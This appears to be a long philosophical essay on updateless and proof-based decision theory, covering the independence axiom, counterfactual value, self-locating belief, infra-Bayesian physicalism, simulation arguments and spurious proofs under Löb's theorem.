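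Scott Garrabrant goes further. In a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, Garrabrant claims that every known argument for expected utility assumes that an agent stops caring about the worlds its observations rule out. Garrabrant's own example of rational agents who break the axiom is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta. Bob prefers Boston, and more strongly. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which would be much better for him than either city and about as good as Boston for her. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

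| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Alice and Bob want to be fair, so they multiply their expected utilities and choose the plan with the highest product. If California were not a possibility, they would choose Boston, with a product of 4, over Atlanta, with 3. But the job offer is possible, so they will go to California if it comes and need a plan in case it doesn't. Falling back on Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 1.4 and Bob 8.2, for a product of 11.48. Falling back on Boston gives them 1 and 8.8, for a product of 8.8. They therefore plan on Atlanta, because Bob does so well if the offer comes that Alice should have her way if it doesn't. Had they added their utilities instead, they would have chosen Boston over Atlanta with or without the possibility of California, as independence requires.

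The offer doesn't come, and someone invites Alice and Bob to pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they now ignore California and compare 4 with 3, they pay for a city they could have planned on for free. They keep the penny if they stick to their plan. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that independence follows if agents must both carry out their plans and consider, at each point, only what is still possible. Alice and Bob meet the first requirement but reject the second, so they don't pay.

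A more cautious couple might foresee that they would switch, and plan on Boston from the start. They avoid the penny trade but settle for a plan they consider worse. *On The Independence Axiom* originally described such couples as safe, but its author accepted a correction from Elliott Thornley. On the usual definition, an agent falls for a money pump if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. The cautious couple would do that if they paid a lawyer to hold them to Atlanta. In this example, the people who lose money plan across all the worlds and then let an observation narrow which worlds they care about.

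Other critics doubted that the couple's plan is good, arguing that Bob would still be happier in Boston in the only world that exists, and that a contract in which he compensates Alice might leave both of them better off. Garrabrant replied that the example assumes they have no efficient way to compensate each other. One critic also proposed counting "Atlanta after no offer" as a different outcome from "Atlanta", which gives the couple an ordinary utility function. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that the axiom would then forbid nothing, because redescribing outcomes in this way can reconcile it with any choice.

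None of this shows that Alice and Bob are irrational, but their preference is unusual. Bob gives up Boston for a benefit that he receives only in worlds that did not come about. He has gained something only if having had a good chance is still worth something to him after the chance is gone.

### Values that reach into other worlds

A related worry is about agents that have to learn what to value. Suppose a designer is unsure whether eating meat is wrong, and builds an updateless agent that starts with a weight of 0.7 on vegetarian values and 0.3 on meat-eating ones. The agent will find itself in either world V, where vegetarian values are correct, or world M, where meat-eating values are correct. Each set of values includes ten units of concern, divided between the two worlds.

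If each set of values puts all ten units on its own world, the agent avoids meat in V and eats it in M, as the designer intended. But vegetarian values could be "nosy" and put five units on each world. In M, they then count against eating meat with a strength of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, while meat-eating values count in favour with a strength of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The agent therefore refuses meat in both worlds, and learning which values are correct doesn't change what it eats.

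People who discussed this "nosy neighbours" problem online noticed that it has a limit. If each set of values has a fixed amount of concern, directing some of it at other worlds leaves less for its own, so the way concern is distributed behaves somewhat like a probability. With equal starting weights, the nosy vegetarians would lose in M, 2.5 to 5.

One participant thought nosy preferences were too irrational to be worth modelling. The participant compared them to thanking Zeus for the news that cows have feelings, then adding that eating cows would have been wrong even if he had said they had none. It would be more sensible, on this view, to think that Zeus might be mistaken, but that is ordinary uncertainty about which world one is in and requires no concern for the other world. The reply was that someone who contemplates a universe whose inhabitants have decided that torture is good can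 reasonably hope that a cosmic ray corrects their values.

If cows feel nothing in world M, a vegetarian who objects to suffering has nothing to object to there, and nosiness looks like confusion. But if the victims in the other universe suffer just as ours do, and only the local opinion of suffering is different, then most people would expect a moral view to include concern for them. So nosy values need not be irrational, but they are a problem for a designer who wants the agent to defer to whatever values it discovers, because an updateless agent keeps giving weight to values that its discoveries have ruled out.

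### The value of what might have been

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, approach the same questions without assuming that other worlds exist. They distinguish two ideas that decision theorists often conflate. *Ethical actualism* is the view that only the actual world matters, so once we know what happened, what would have happened otherwise makes no difference to how good things are. *Separability* is the view that the value of a result in one state does not depend on the results in other states, which is roughly what the independence axiom requires. The economist Paul Samuelson defended independence by arguing that if a coin lands heads it doesn't land tails, so the prize for one should not affect the choice of a prize for the other. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this argument supports at most ethical actualism, and that ethical actualism does not entail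 separability.

An agent can have separable preferences without being an ethical actualist. An agent that pays Omega after the coin lands heads still cares what happens on tails, but it values what happens on each side separately and adds up the results. Alice and Bob reject both ethical actualism and separability.

Many people share a preference that the economist Peter Diamond described. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal claims to it, they would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. Expected utility theory cannot accommodate this preference if the only outcomes are "Ann gets it" and "Bob gets it", because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the utilities of those two outcomes, and an average of two numbers is never greater than both.

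Bradley and Stefánsson solve this by extending Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent assigns probabilities and desirabilities to propositions. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Jeffrey treats each of these ways as a possible world, while Bradley and Stefánsson treat it as a list ⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩, where w is the actual world and each wᵢ is the world that would be actual if some supposition were true. They assign utility to the whole list, so two lists with the same actual world can differ in value.

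The agent can now distinguish between Bob getting the kidney on heads when Ann would have got it on tails, and Bob getting it on heads when he would have got it on tails too. Suppose saving either patient is worth 1, plus 0.2 if the other patient had a real chance. Tossing the coin is then worth 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, while giving the kidney to one of them outright is worth 1. The coin toss is no better than either of its possible results, because each result includes the fact that the other patient could have got the kidney.

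The Allais preferences work in a similar way, with regret in place of fairness. In the first choice, anyone who gambles and wins nothing knows that the safe option would have paid $2,400 for certain. Suppose utility equals dollars and this regret lowers the utility of winning nothing by r. The gamble then has an expected utility of 2,409 − r/100, compared with 2,400 for the safe option, so the agent chooses the safe option if r is more than 900. In the second choice, no option guarantees a prize, so the regret does not arise. The agent chooses the riskier option because its expected utility is 825, compared with 816 for the other.

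Others had already suggested writing "fair" or "with regret" into the outcomes. Bradley and Stefánsson object that this explains nothing without an account of what makes an outcome fair. In their theory, fairness and regret are relations between what happened and what would have happened, and the agent's preferences among propositions about these facts and counterfactuals must still satisfy Jeffrey's axioms. They admit that the explanation is partial, since it leaves open why such relations should matter to anyone. Their theory also rules out much less than expected utility theory does, because it lets utilities vary from list to list.

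Bradley and Stefánsson go on to prove that, given a standard assumption about conditionals, an agent's desirabilities are expected utilities if and only if two conditions hold. The first is a strong form of ethical actualism. The second is that what is the case is probabilistically independent of what would have been the case under any false supposition. The second condition is very hard to accept. If you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize, and the one you open is empty, you can be sure that you would have won by opening the other. They conclude that rationality does not require maximising expected utility. A defender of Savage could answer that this result depends on treating acts as bundles of conditionals that the agent has beliefs about, which Savage's theory does not do.

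Their framework also suggests a reading of the agent who pays Omega that McAllister did not consider. The agent could care only about the actual world, but count among the things that matter there the fact that it would have received $10,000 if the coin had landed tails. It would not need to care about other worlds or have a private standard of rightness. It pays if that fact is worth more to it than $100, which is 1% of the value of actually receiving the $10,000 and the same threshold as k = 100. The theory does not require an agent to value the fact that much, or at all. Someone with Allais's preferences finds some losses worse because of what could have happened instead, and an agent that felt this way about the $10,000 it could have received would have another reason to keep its $100.

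## Deciding which occurrences of the agent count

One reason for paying Omega was that the agent might be Omega's simulation. The umbrella program is in a similar position when it receives a "rain" forecast. It is controlling the robot in the worlds where the forecast really is "rain", and it is the sponsor's test copy in those where the forecast is "dry". The program's input doesn't distinguish between these cases.

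The same algorithm could also run many times in a single world. Philosophers usually assume that each occurrence can wonder which one it is, and that some beliefs about the answer are more reasonable than others. Some decision theorists would rather drop the question. Others replace it with a question about physics, or about what the agent will experience next.

### Beliefs about which one you are

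Suppose the program answers with a *self-locating belief*, a belief about which person, copy or moment it is. It assigns a probability of 0.56 to being the controller and 0.44 to being the test copy. These are the combined weights of the worlds with each forecast. Taking the umbrella then comes to 2.8 and leaving it to 5.2, as in updateless decision theory, so the program leaves it behind. The programs that averaged only 6.0 had assumed that they were controlling the robot.

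This agreement holds only if the test copy, which has no robot, cares about a bonus that the robot elsewhere in its world will collect. A test copy that cared only about itself would have no reason to prefer either answer.

The philosopher Emily Adlam, in *Against Self-Location* (2024), would call the program's uncertainty superficial. A *centred world* is a possible world with a place, time or observer marked inside it. Uncertainty about which centred world one is in is *superficial* if the candidates belong to different possible worlds, and *pure* if they all belong to the same one. Someone who wakes without an alarm may not know the time, but in each possible world they woke at only one time that morning. Processes in the body determine when they wake, so a good estimate of the time reflects how those processes work.

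Adlam illustrates pure uncertainty with a case from Adam Elga. A man who believes he is Dr Evil receives a credible message that somebody has made a duplicate of Dr Evil with exactly the same experiences, so he no longer knows which of the two he is. There are physical facts about how each man came to exist, but no further process put him in one body or the other.

Uncertainty about which possible world is real is easy to confuse with uncertainty about who one is within that world. Suppose a machine replaces a woman with two identical copies, and a technician dyes one copy's hair blue and the other's green before either can look. The probability that the left copy has blue hair depends on how the technician chose, and it concerns which of two possible worlds is real. If we hold fixed that the left copy's hair is blue, the only question left is "Which one am I?", which only the copies can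 ask.

Adlam argues that no probabilities for the answers are more rational than any others. A gambler who wants to win as much as possible over many coin tosses has good reason to bet as if the probabilities match how often the coin lands each way, because other ways of betting do worse. The copies have no such guide. Suppose each can buy a 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if her hair is blue. Since they think alike, either both buy or neither does. If both buy, they lose 20 cents between them, but the blue-haired copy gains 40. A copy who wants the two of them to be as rich as possible refuses, while a copy who cares only about whoever has blue hair buys. When a copy sets a probability for "my hair is blue", she is choosing between these goals.

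The usual recommendation is to treat all one's duplicates as equally likely. Adlam denies that this is a basic principle of rationality, drawing on Bertrand's paradox, in which treating every case as equally likely gives different answers depending on how we divide up the cases.

The argument from betting may not be enough by itself, because bets about rain can't separate belief from caring either. But a belief about rain can match the weather well or badly. Adlam's strongest point is that in pure uncertainty there is no process for the belief to match.

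### Letting the question go

Vladimir Nesov suggested in a 2014 comment on a forum post by Benya (2014), *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, that the agent doesn't need to distinguish its locations at all. He had argued in 2010 that an algorithm can't care about the actual world. In the 2014 comment, he wrote that an agent making a decision has only a map to work with, which is a theory that describes events and may estimate their probability and utility. If several worlds contain agents with the same map, those agents all take the same actions and revise their maps in the same way, so distinguishing the worlds doesn't help explain how the agent reasons.

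This seems right as a claim about outputs. The umbrella program's worlds still differ in ways that matter to it, but it can represent all of them, along with their weights and the sponsor's test copies, and leave out only its own location among them. Dai's rule works this way.

This doesn't settle how much each occurrence should contribute to the result. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and runs one copy of the agent on heads and ten on tails. Each copy can take a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails, but doesn't know how the coin landed. All the copies have the same input, so either all of them take the bet or none do.

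| How results add up | Heads | Tails | Expected value of betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over copies | 3 | −10 | −3.5 |
| Count each world once | 3 | −1 | +1 |

The algorithm's code and input are the same in both rows, but the utility function differs. If the copies share a bank account, the account loses 3.5 on average, and an agent that cares about the balance should refuse. If winning is a pleasant experience and losing is an unpleasant one, the agent has to decide whether ten identical disappointments are worse than one. If the ten copies together count as m separate people, the bet is worth 1.5 − 0.5m, so the agent takes it if m is less than 3.

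Using self-locating beliefs doesn't avoid this choice. If a copy thinks it is equally likely to be any of the eleven possible copies, it assigns heads a probability of 1/11, values the bet at (3 − 10)/11, or about −0.64, and refuses. If it keeps the probability at 1/2, it values the bet at +1 and accepts. Adlam thinks the argument against pure self-locating beliefs supports keeping the probability at 1/2 in cases like this.

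Even these numbers apply only if each copy considers just its own bet. Suppose a copy has the 1/11 belief but realises that its choice settles what all ten copies do on tails. If it then counts all ten losses as its own, it counts the extra copies twice, once in the probability and once in the payoff. With a prize of 12 on heads instead of 3, betting gains the shared account (12 − 10)/2 = 1 on average, but this copy would calculate an expected gain of (12 − 100)/11 = −8 and refuse. An agent that plans for all the copies at once and gives heads a probability of 1/2 can't make this mistake.

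In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) describes how a view about copied experiences can look like a belief about a coin. The example is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers wake her once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of each waking. The puzzle is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. If she bets $1 on heads at each waking, she must win $2 when the coin lands heads to break even on average, because she loses $1 twice when it lands tails. Those odds are fair for a probability of 1/3.

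Now suppose the prize is chocolate. At each waking she can choose to have a piece if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a random number generator succeeds, which it does with probability p. If every piece counts, the coin gives her half a piece on average and the generator gives her 1.5p, so she is indifferent when p is 1/3. But she may think that eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it both times is no better than eating it once. Then all that matters is the chance of eating at least one piece. The coin makes this 1/2, and the generator makes it

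½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²)

which equals 1/2 when p is about 0.382. Matolcsi's own view is that the second chocolate adds something but less than the first, which would put her "probability" of heads somewhere between 0.333 and 0.382. Matolcsi concludes that in cases like this we should ask which choice she faces and stop asking for the probability.

### Which computations a universe runs

Adding up over copies requires a way to count them. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy doubts that there is one. There is no obvious point at which two copies become one. Two servers running the same AI in separate rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do if someone moves them into the same room. It is unclear whether a single computer counts as one copy or two if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays, or if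 it just has thicker wires.

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel ask whether a physical universe runs a given computation at all, instead of counting the agent's occurrences. The usual mathematical models of an ideal agent separate it sharply from its environment, and their hypotheses are about what the agent will observe. To turn the laws of physics alone into such a hypothesis, one must add *bridge rules* that translate fields and particles into, for example, the pixels of the agent's camera.

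Bridge rules make every hypothesis longer, and they favour the agent's own viewpoint in odd ways. If someone throws a towel over the agent's camera, all the pixels go black. That event is very simple to describe in terms of pixels, so the agent could take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever it happens. A physicist would dismiss this idea because nothing in physics makes that camera special.

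In Kosoy and Appel's theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the output of every program. The two are connected. If a computer is about to display the result of a calculation, then whatever number appears on the screen is the calculation's output. Their *bridge transform* uses such connections to work out which programs the universe runs. In outline, we compare how the universe would look if a program returned 0 with how it would look if the program returned 1:

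- If it would look exactly the same, we have no reason to think that the universe runs the program.
- If no state of the universe is possible under both outputs, the universe certainly runs it.
- If the possible states partly overlap, the size of the overlap limits how likely it is that the program isn't running.

Suppose a lamp shows either red or green, and it shows red with probability 0.9 if the program returns 0 and 0.2 if it returns 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 on red and 0.1 on green, so the chance that the program isn't running is at most 0.3.

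Formally, let Γ be the set of all ways of assigning outputs to programs, and Φ the set of physical states. The hypothesis is a belief about pairs from Φ × Γ. The transform turns it into a belief about Φ × 2^Γ × Γ, where a member of 2^Γ is a set of assignments that the physical facts don't distinguish. If every assignment in the set gives a program the same output, the universe runs that program. The belief may be a set of probability distributions when the agent has no basis for choosing just one, and the agent then judges each policy by its worst expected result within that set. This is the "infra-Bayesian" part of the name.

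An agent that knows its own source code can use the transform to find itself without a separate bridge rule. The umbrella program checks whether a universe would differ depending on what the program returns for "rain". If so, that universe runs the program on "rain", and the hypothesis predicts that the program will receive this forecast.

Kosoy and Appel make the agent responsible for its output on a history only if the universe also runs the agent on every earlier stage of that history. A copy that someone starts with an invented past therefore counts as part of the environment rather than the agent. Without this condition, the agent could never rule out that its memories were false and could not learn anything from them. A copy that someone pauses and restarts years later still counts as the agent, because only the sequence of observations and actions has to be continuous.

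This restores a fact about whether the agent exists with a certain input, but not about how many copies of it do. In the ten-copy bet, the tails universe either runs the agent on that input or doesn't, so a selfish agent of this kind counts each world once and takes the bet. Copies become distinct only when they see different things. For such cases, Kosoy and Appel define selfish preferences by the result of the best-off copy. If nine of the tails copies lost 100 and the tenth won 3, the agent would score tails as a win of 3.

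That definition is one choice among several, but part of its strangeness comes from the theory itself. The transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of the universe might always reveal another computation. An agent that plans for the worst case gains nothing by preventing a computation, since in the worst case the universe runs it anyway. So the agent can prefer that a program run, or be indifferent, but it can't prefer that the program not run. For a selfish agent, death is the worst possible outcome and extra copies can never make things worse. An agent that cares about others can't object to a program just because it simulates someone in misery.

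Kosoy and Appel call this "an odd state of affairs" and don't claim to know how to interpret it. They suggest that people may not be the kind of agent the theory describes, or that something is wrong with the formalism, and they also consider accepting the consequence. Accepting it would be hard for anyone who cares about other worlds because people suffer in them.

### Starting from the agent's present state

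The physicist Markus Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to destructively scan their brain and then simulate them. The patient asks, "Will I really wake up in the computer simulation?" The doctor laughs and says there is nothing to be uncertain about, because the only facts are that there is a human being now and there will be a simulation later.

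Müller agrees that no physical theory answers the patient's question, and that no outside observer could check an answer, because the simulated person will say they woke up whether or not the patient did. Giving every copy equal probability works only in simple cases. Suppose there are infinitely many copies, each very slightly less like the patient than the one before. Their equal probabilities can't add up to 1, and there is no natural point at which to stop counting copies.

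Müller takes the patient's question as basic and leaves the world out of his starting assumptions. His first postulate is that there is a set of *self states*, patterns that one can be at a given moment, and that an agent's self state determines every fact about it at that moment, including what follows about its past and future. His second postulate is that an agent in state x will next be in some state y, and the chance of each y is whatever a universal method of induction would predict from x. Induction means extending past regularities into the future, and a universal method is one that works in a very wide range of environments. Regularities in the agent's present state therefore tend to continue.

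On this view, the agent is the pattern that its occurrences share, and it isn't located at any one of them. Müller suggests that it think of itself as the whole class of things that realise the pattern. The external world is derived rather than assumed at the start. Müller argues that agents' experiences will usually unfold very much as if the agents were part of a world with simple laws of chance.

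The view offers an answer to a problem in cosmology. If the universe is large enough, particles moving at random will occasionally form a *Boltzmann brain*, which by chance has the same thoughts and memories as an ordinary person. Some models predict vastly more of these than ordinary brains. If we count copies under such a model, we should expect to be Boltzmann brains and to see our surroundings dissolve into chaos. Müller replies that an agent isn't any particular copy, and that its next state doesn't depend on how many copies of each kind there are. Because its memories are orderly, it should expect that order to continue. Müller also concludes that switching off a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people in it.

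The number of copies doesn't change what the agent should expect in the ten-copy bet either. An agent that remembers many fair coin tosses should presumably expect about a 50% chance of finding that this one landed heads, however many copies are made on tails. If it cares only about what it will experience next, it values the bet at +1. If the winnings go into a shared account, the account still loses 3.5 on average. Müller's postulates are about what the agent should expect, so they don't determine what it should want.

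Müller's postulates also go beyond what Nesov's argument needs. Nesov and Müller both treat an agent as something common to all its occurrences, but Nesov's agent only has to choose an output, while Müller's has an objective chance of each possible next experience. The evidence for such chances is weak. Müller argues that people will need guidance in cases like the patient's, but wanting guidance doesn't show that there is an answer to find. Müller also argues that quantum theory is already best understood as telling agents what to expect to observe, but the doctor could accept everything the theory predicts about experiments without accepting the second postulate. Müller presents the postulates as a framework that researchers could make precise in different ways.

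### Selfishness and anticipation

Preferences about oneself are hardest to fit into a theory that evaluates all occurrences together. Suppose the message to Dr Evil adds that the duplicate will be punished unless he surrenders. The two men reason alike, so either both surrender or neither does. If both surrender, the real Dr Evil loses his empire, a loss of 10. If neither does, the duplicate is punished, a loss of 100.

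A man who wants the best total for the two would surrender, and a man loyal only to the original Dr Evil would not. A man who wants what is best for "me" has to decide how much each candidate's fate counts. If he gives weight q to the duplicate and 1 − q to the original, he surrenders when 100q > 10(1 − q), or q > 1/11. Those who accept self-locating beliefs say that q is the probability that he is the duplicate. If Adlam is right, q only measures how far his selfishness extends to each man.

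An updateless agent can work with any value of q, but its designer has to choose one. The instruction "look after yourself" is clear for a robot with a single controller but incomplete for an algorithm with several.

Matolcsi proposes that anticipating an event is just spending time thinking about its consequences, which is useful if the event happens and a waste if it doesn't. Anticipation is then a kind of bet of one's time, and being surprised means having bet on something other than what happened. This explains well why people anticipate things, without needing a separate fact about which future experience will be one's own.

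The updateless approach doesn't give the dying patient much of an answer, because the patient has already signed the contract and has nothing left to plan. An updateless agent could still judge whether signing was a good idea by comparing how much it values the simulated life with what that life cost. The patient may accept that judgment and still want to know whether to expect to wake up in the simulation or to experience nothing. Müller thinks this question has an answer, while the doctor thinks there is nothing more to ask.

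### Minds that never run

The copies discussed so far have all been running somewhere. Benya, who also posts as Benja, calls a mind whose program never runs an *l-zombie*, short for "logical philosophical zombie". If programs exist as mathematical objects, then every person who could in principle be simulated exists at least as an l-zombie. A program's steps are the same whether or not any machine carries them out, and they may include a persuasive argument that the program must be running, so it is unclear how anyone could rule out being an l-zombie.

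Critics answered, in line with McAllister's picture, that an l-zombie doesn't conclude anything, just as a calculator nobody switches on never displays the sum of 6 and 9. Others pointed out that π has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it, and that a decision procedure has an output in the same sense. These replies are compatible, because a program can have a definite output without anyone doing any thinking, and decision theory needs only the output.

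L-zombies, agents whose algorithms are never run, matter to decisions when an agent's choice affects whether it ever runs. Suppose Omega proves mathematically what an algorithm S would return if asked for $100. If the answer is "pay", Omega builds a robot that runs S, gives it a pleasant life, and at some point asks it for the money. The robot might then reason that it already exists and can safely refuse. But an algorithm that reasons this way returns "refuse", so Omega never builds its robot, and the premise "I already exist" in its reasoning is false. An agent that evaluates its output without first assuming that it is running will pay, as long as the life is worth more to it than $100.

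The bridge transform can count a program as running even when no machine has gone through its steps. If S returns "refuse", there is no robot, and no machine has executed S. But the universe would have contained a robot if the output had been different, so by Kosoy and Appel's test the universe does run S on that input, and what looked like an l-zombie is not one. The test detects whether physical facts depend on a program's output. It can settle whether anybody has an experience as a result only for someone who already believes that running a computation in this broad sense is enough for experience.

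### Deciding what to do in a possible simulation

Matolcsi argues that under most definitions of probability, we are probably in a simulation. We seem to live in the short period when a species either spreads to other planets or dies out. The minds alive in such periods use a tiny part of the energy that a civilisation spread across a galaxy could control. Matolcsi estimates that simulated cases would far outweigh real ones even if there were only a one-in-a-billion chance that such a civilisation would spend a billionth of its resources on simulating minds like ours. The simulations that use the fewest resources are brief and may contain only one person making one decision. The probability that it will rain when you step outside would then depend mostly on what weather the simulators chose.

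The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to an earlier step in this argument. Schwarz argues that rational people give negligible credence to scenarios in which their experience radically deceives them, even when their evidence can't exclude such scenarios. Many simulation scenarios seem to be like this, so they start with a very low probability. Schwarz grants that this reasoning is too quick, because David Chalmers has argued that most of our everyday beliefs could be true inside a simulation.

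Matolcsi doubts that the probability that you are in a simulation is well defined, and doesn't try to lower it. We could try to measure it with a bet, by asking when you would be indifferent between a happy planet appearing if you are in a simulation and a happy planet appearing if a random number generator succeeds. But a planet inside the simulation could differ greatly in value from one outside it, and the concept of probability doesn't determine which to use in the bet.

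In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi proposes comparing acts directly by their effects. The agent considers every decision in any world that is logically correlated with the present one, and adds up the consequences, weighted by how much it cares about each world and moment. Suppose there are a billion simulated runs of an agent for each one outside. In a simulation, a choice changes things by 1 unit before somebody switches the machine off. Outside, the same choice affects the future of a civilisation and changes things by 10¹⁵ units. If we count runs, the chance of being outside is about one in a billion. If we count effects, the run outside accounts for 99.9999% of what the choice changes. The agent should therefore act almost entirely as if it were outside, whatever it thinks its chances are. For everyday matters such as rain, Matolcsi still uses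 probabilities, assuming we are not in a simulation.

This works only for an agent that wants to do as much good as possible and adds up the good across its occurrences. Matolcsi acknowledges this assumption. An agent that only wants to stay dry this afternoon has no larger effects to consider. Its simulated afternoons outnumber the real one by a billion to one, so if it counts every run equally, it should decide whether to take an umbrella by guessing how simulators set the weather. Schwarz's answer would also help this agent, because it reduces the probability of being in a simulation, not just the importance of what happens there.

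## Stating preferences over programs and mathematical structures

If the umbrella program's designer stated the program's preferences in terms of physical objects, the designer would need extra rules to cover the sponsor's test copies, which control no robot. Dai's rule needs no such additions because it defines preferences over how programs run. An agent with these preferences cares about a physical universe only as the history that one of these programs produces. It is therefore unclear whether something has to exist for the agent to have preferences about it.

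### From programs to all of mathematics

The umbrella program's utility function depends on whether the robot got wet in each of four programs' execution histories. The designer doesn't have to specify whether a machine is running any of these programs, because each step of a program follows from its code and from the output of S wherever the program calls S.

Some preferences may not fit this format. The laws of physics could involve quantities that no program can compute, and a person might care about something that isn't a process and so has no steps to record. Dai therefore suggests a more general version in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a utility function over combinations of sentences in formal set theory, which can define nearly everything mathematicians study. One sentence could define the structure of a universe, and another could state that a certain pattern in it, the robot,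 is wet. The agent would then try to make all of mathematics turn out as well as possible. It could not change the fact that there are 25 primes below 100, for example, because it could influence only the parts of mathematics that logically depend on its output, and only as far as it could reason about them.

Dai gives two reasons for making this the default. The first is that we can't rule out Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists physically. In that case the agent cares about all structures because they might be real, so reality still matters. The second is that we can't rule out that we care about some structures directly, in which case the agent would care about them even if Tegmark were wrong and they didn't exist physically.

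### How an agent controls a constant

Dai left open how an agent should work out what follows from each possible output. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, showed that a search for proofs can do the job in simple cases. The example is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Let agent() return 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both. The whole situation is then a short program:

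```
world():
    closed = 0 if agent() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0
    return closed + extra
```

The first line of the calculation is the predictor's and the second is the agent's choice. The agent can read the code of both programs. It searches, up to some maximum length, for proofs of statements of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u". When the search is over, it picks the statement with the largest u and returns the a in that statement. Two of these statements are easy to prove from the code of world():

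- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

So the agent returns 1 and gets the million.

The second statement has a false premise, because agent() in fact returns 1, and in standard logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000" is also true, but the agent can't find a proof of it. If it did, it would return 2, because 5,000,000 would be the largest value on its list. The premise would then be true, and it would be provable in arithmetic that world() returns both 1,000 and 5,000,000, which can't happen if arithmetic is consistent.

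Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, calls these conditional statements *moral arguments*, because proving one can justify an action. He points out that the agent's control is strange, because world() takes no input, so its value is a constant fixed by its code. That constant was 1,000,000 all along, so the agent doesn't change it from 1,000. But the agent can't work out its own output in advance, and it can make "agent() = 1" true by returning 1. Everything that follows from that statement is then also true, including "world() = 1,000,000".

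Nesov calls this *ambient control*, and the theory of it *ambient decision theory*. The agent exerts control wherever its output has logical consequences. Suppose the predictor uses a program agent2() that is written quite differently from agent() but always gives the same output as agent(). If the agent can prove that the outputs are equal, it reaches the same two conclusions as before. But a designer could make this harder by giving the agent a version of world() with a slot marked for its action. The agent might then vary what goes in the slot, treat agent2() as fixed and conclude that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, as a causal decision theorist would. Nesov recommends giving the agent only definitions of itself and of what it values, and leaving it to discover how they are connected.

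In a sequel, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), Nesov no longer requires that what the agent controls be a program. Let A stand for the agent's actual output and U for the actual utility. The agent's code defines A, and any set of axioms that specifies a value can define U. The agent looks for proofs of "if A = a, then U = u" and takes the action with the highest proven utility. Nesov calls the definition of U the agent's *preference*. It could refer to real numbers, infinite sets or anything else that a formal theory can define.

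The agent's preference has to be the definition of U, not its value. In Newcomb's problem, U is 1,000,000. If the designer had instead defined U as "one million", its value would be the same, but nothing the agent did could affect it. The agent must also be unable to prove what it will output while it is still deciding. If it could prove that A = 2, it could also prove that A = 1 leads to any payoff, and would return 1 instead.

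In this theory, the "actual" utility is whatever value is specified by its definition. Nesov says that the agent values only this one outcome, and that other possible worlds appear only as steps in its reasoning about what each output would imply. A designer can build an agent that pays Omega in counterfactual mugging by defining its utility U as the average of the balances after heads and after tails. Both sides of the coin are then part of one mathematical fact that the agent cares about, so it makes no difference which side came up in the physical world.

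### Valid proofs that mislead

An agent that acts on proofs can go wrong even if every proof is correct. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and it follows any valid proof that one choice is best. A malicious program searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields nothing. If it finds one, it gives the proof to the agent.

If there is such a proof, the agent will take the $5. The claim about the $10 then has a false premise, so the whole statement is true. The statement is therefore true if it is provable. The logician Martin Löb showed that whenever a system such as arithmetic can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can also prove the statement itself. So the proof exists, the malicious program finds it, and the agent takes the $5.

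Conclusions like this are called *spurious*. Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, constructs an agent that fails this way because it trusts any proof that passes its checks, and credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. Slepnev's earlier agent is safer because it keeps searching. It would also prove that taking the $10 yields $10, so a spurious proof would lead to the kind of contradiction we ruled out in Newcomb's problem. But this protection depends on searching for long enough, and the problem's definition doesn't specify how long that is.

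Slepnev and Nesov later described an agent with no such limit. It has an *oracle*, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a statement is provable. The agent first checks whether there is any act it provably won't take, and if so, takes it. A system that proves only truths can't prove that the agent will avoid a particular act, because the agent would then take that act. Each act then has at most one provable payoff, and the agent takes the act with the best one. This agent solves Newcomb's problem, but no computer can implement its oracle.

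The only provable payoff for an act may still be the wrong one. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world with two acts. Act 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) is consistent and nothing if it isn't. Act 2 pays 5. The agent takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 would pay 10.

If there were such a proof, the agent would take act 1, and we could prove this in arithmetic by following the agent's code. We could then prove in arithmetic that the payoff is 10, and therefore that arithmetic is consistent. But Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. So there is no such proof, and the agent takes act 2.

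This argument can be carried out within arithmetic, so arithmetic proves that if the agent takes act 1, arithmetic is inconsistent and act 1 pays nothing. But arithmetic is consistent, so it seems clear that act 1 would have paid 10. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that the genuine consequences of an act have shorter proofs than the spurious ones, but here only the spurious consequence has a proof.

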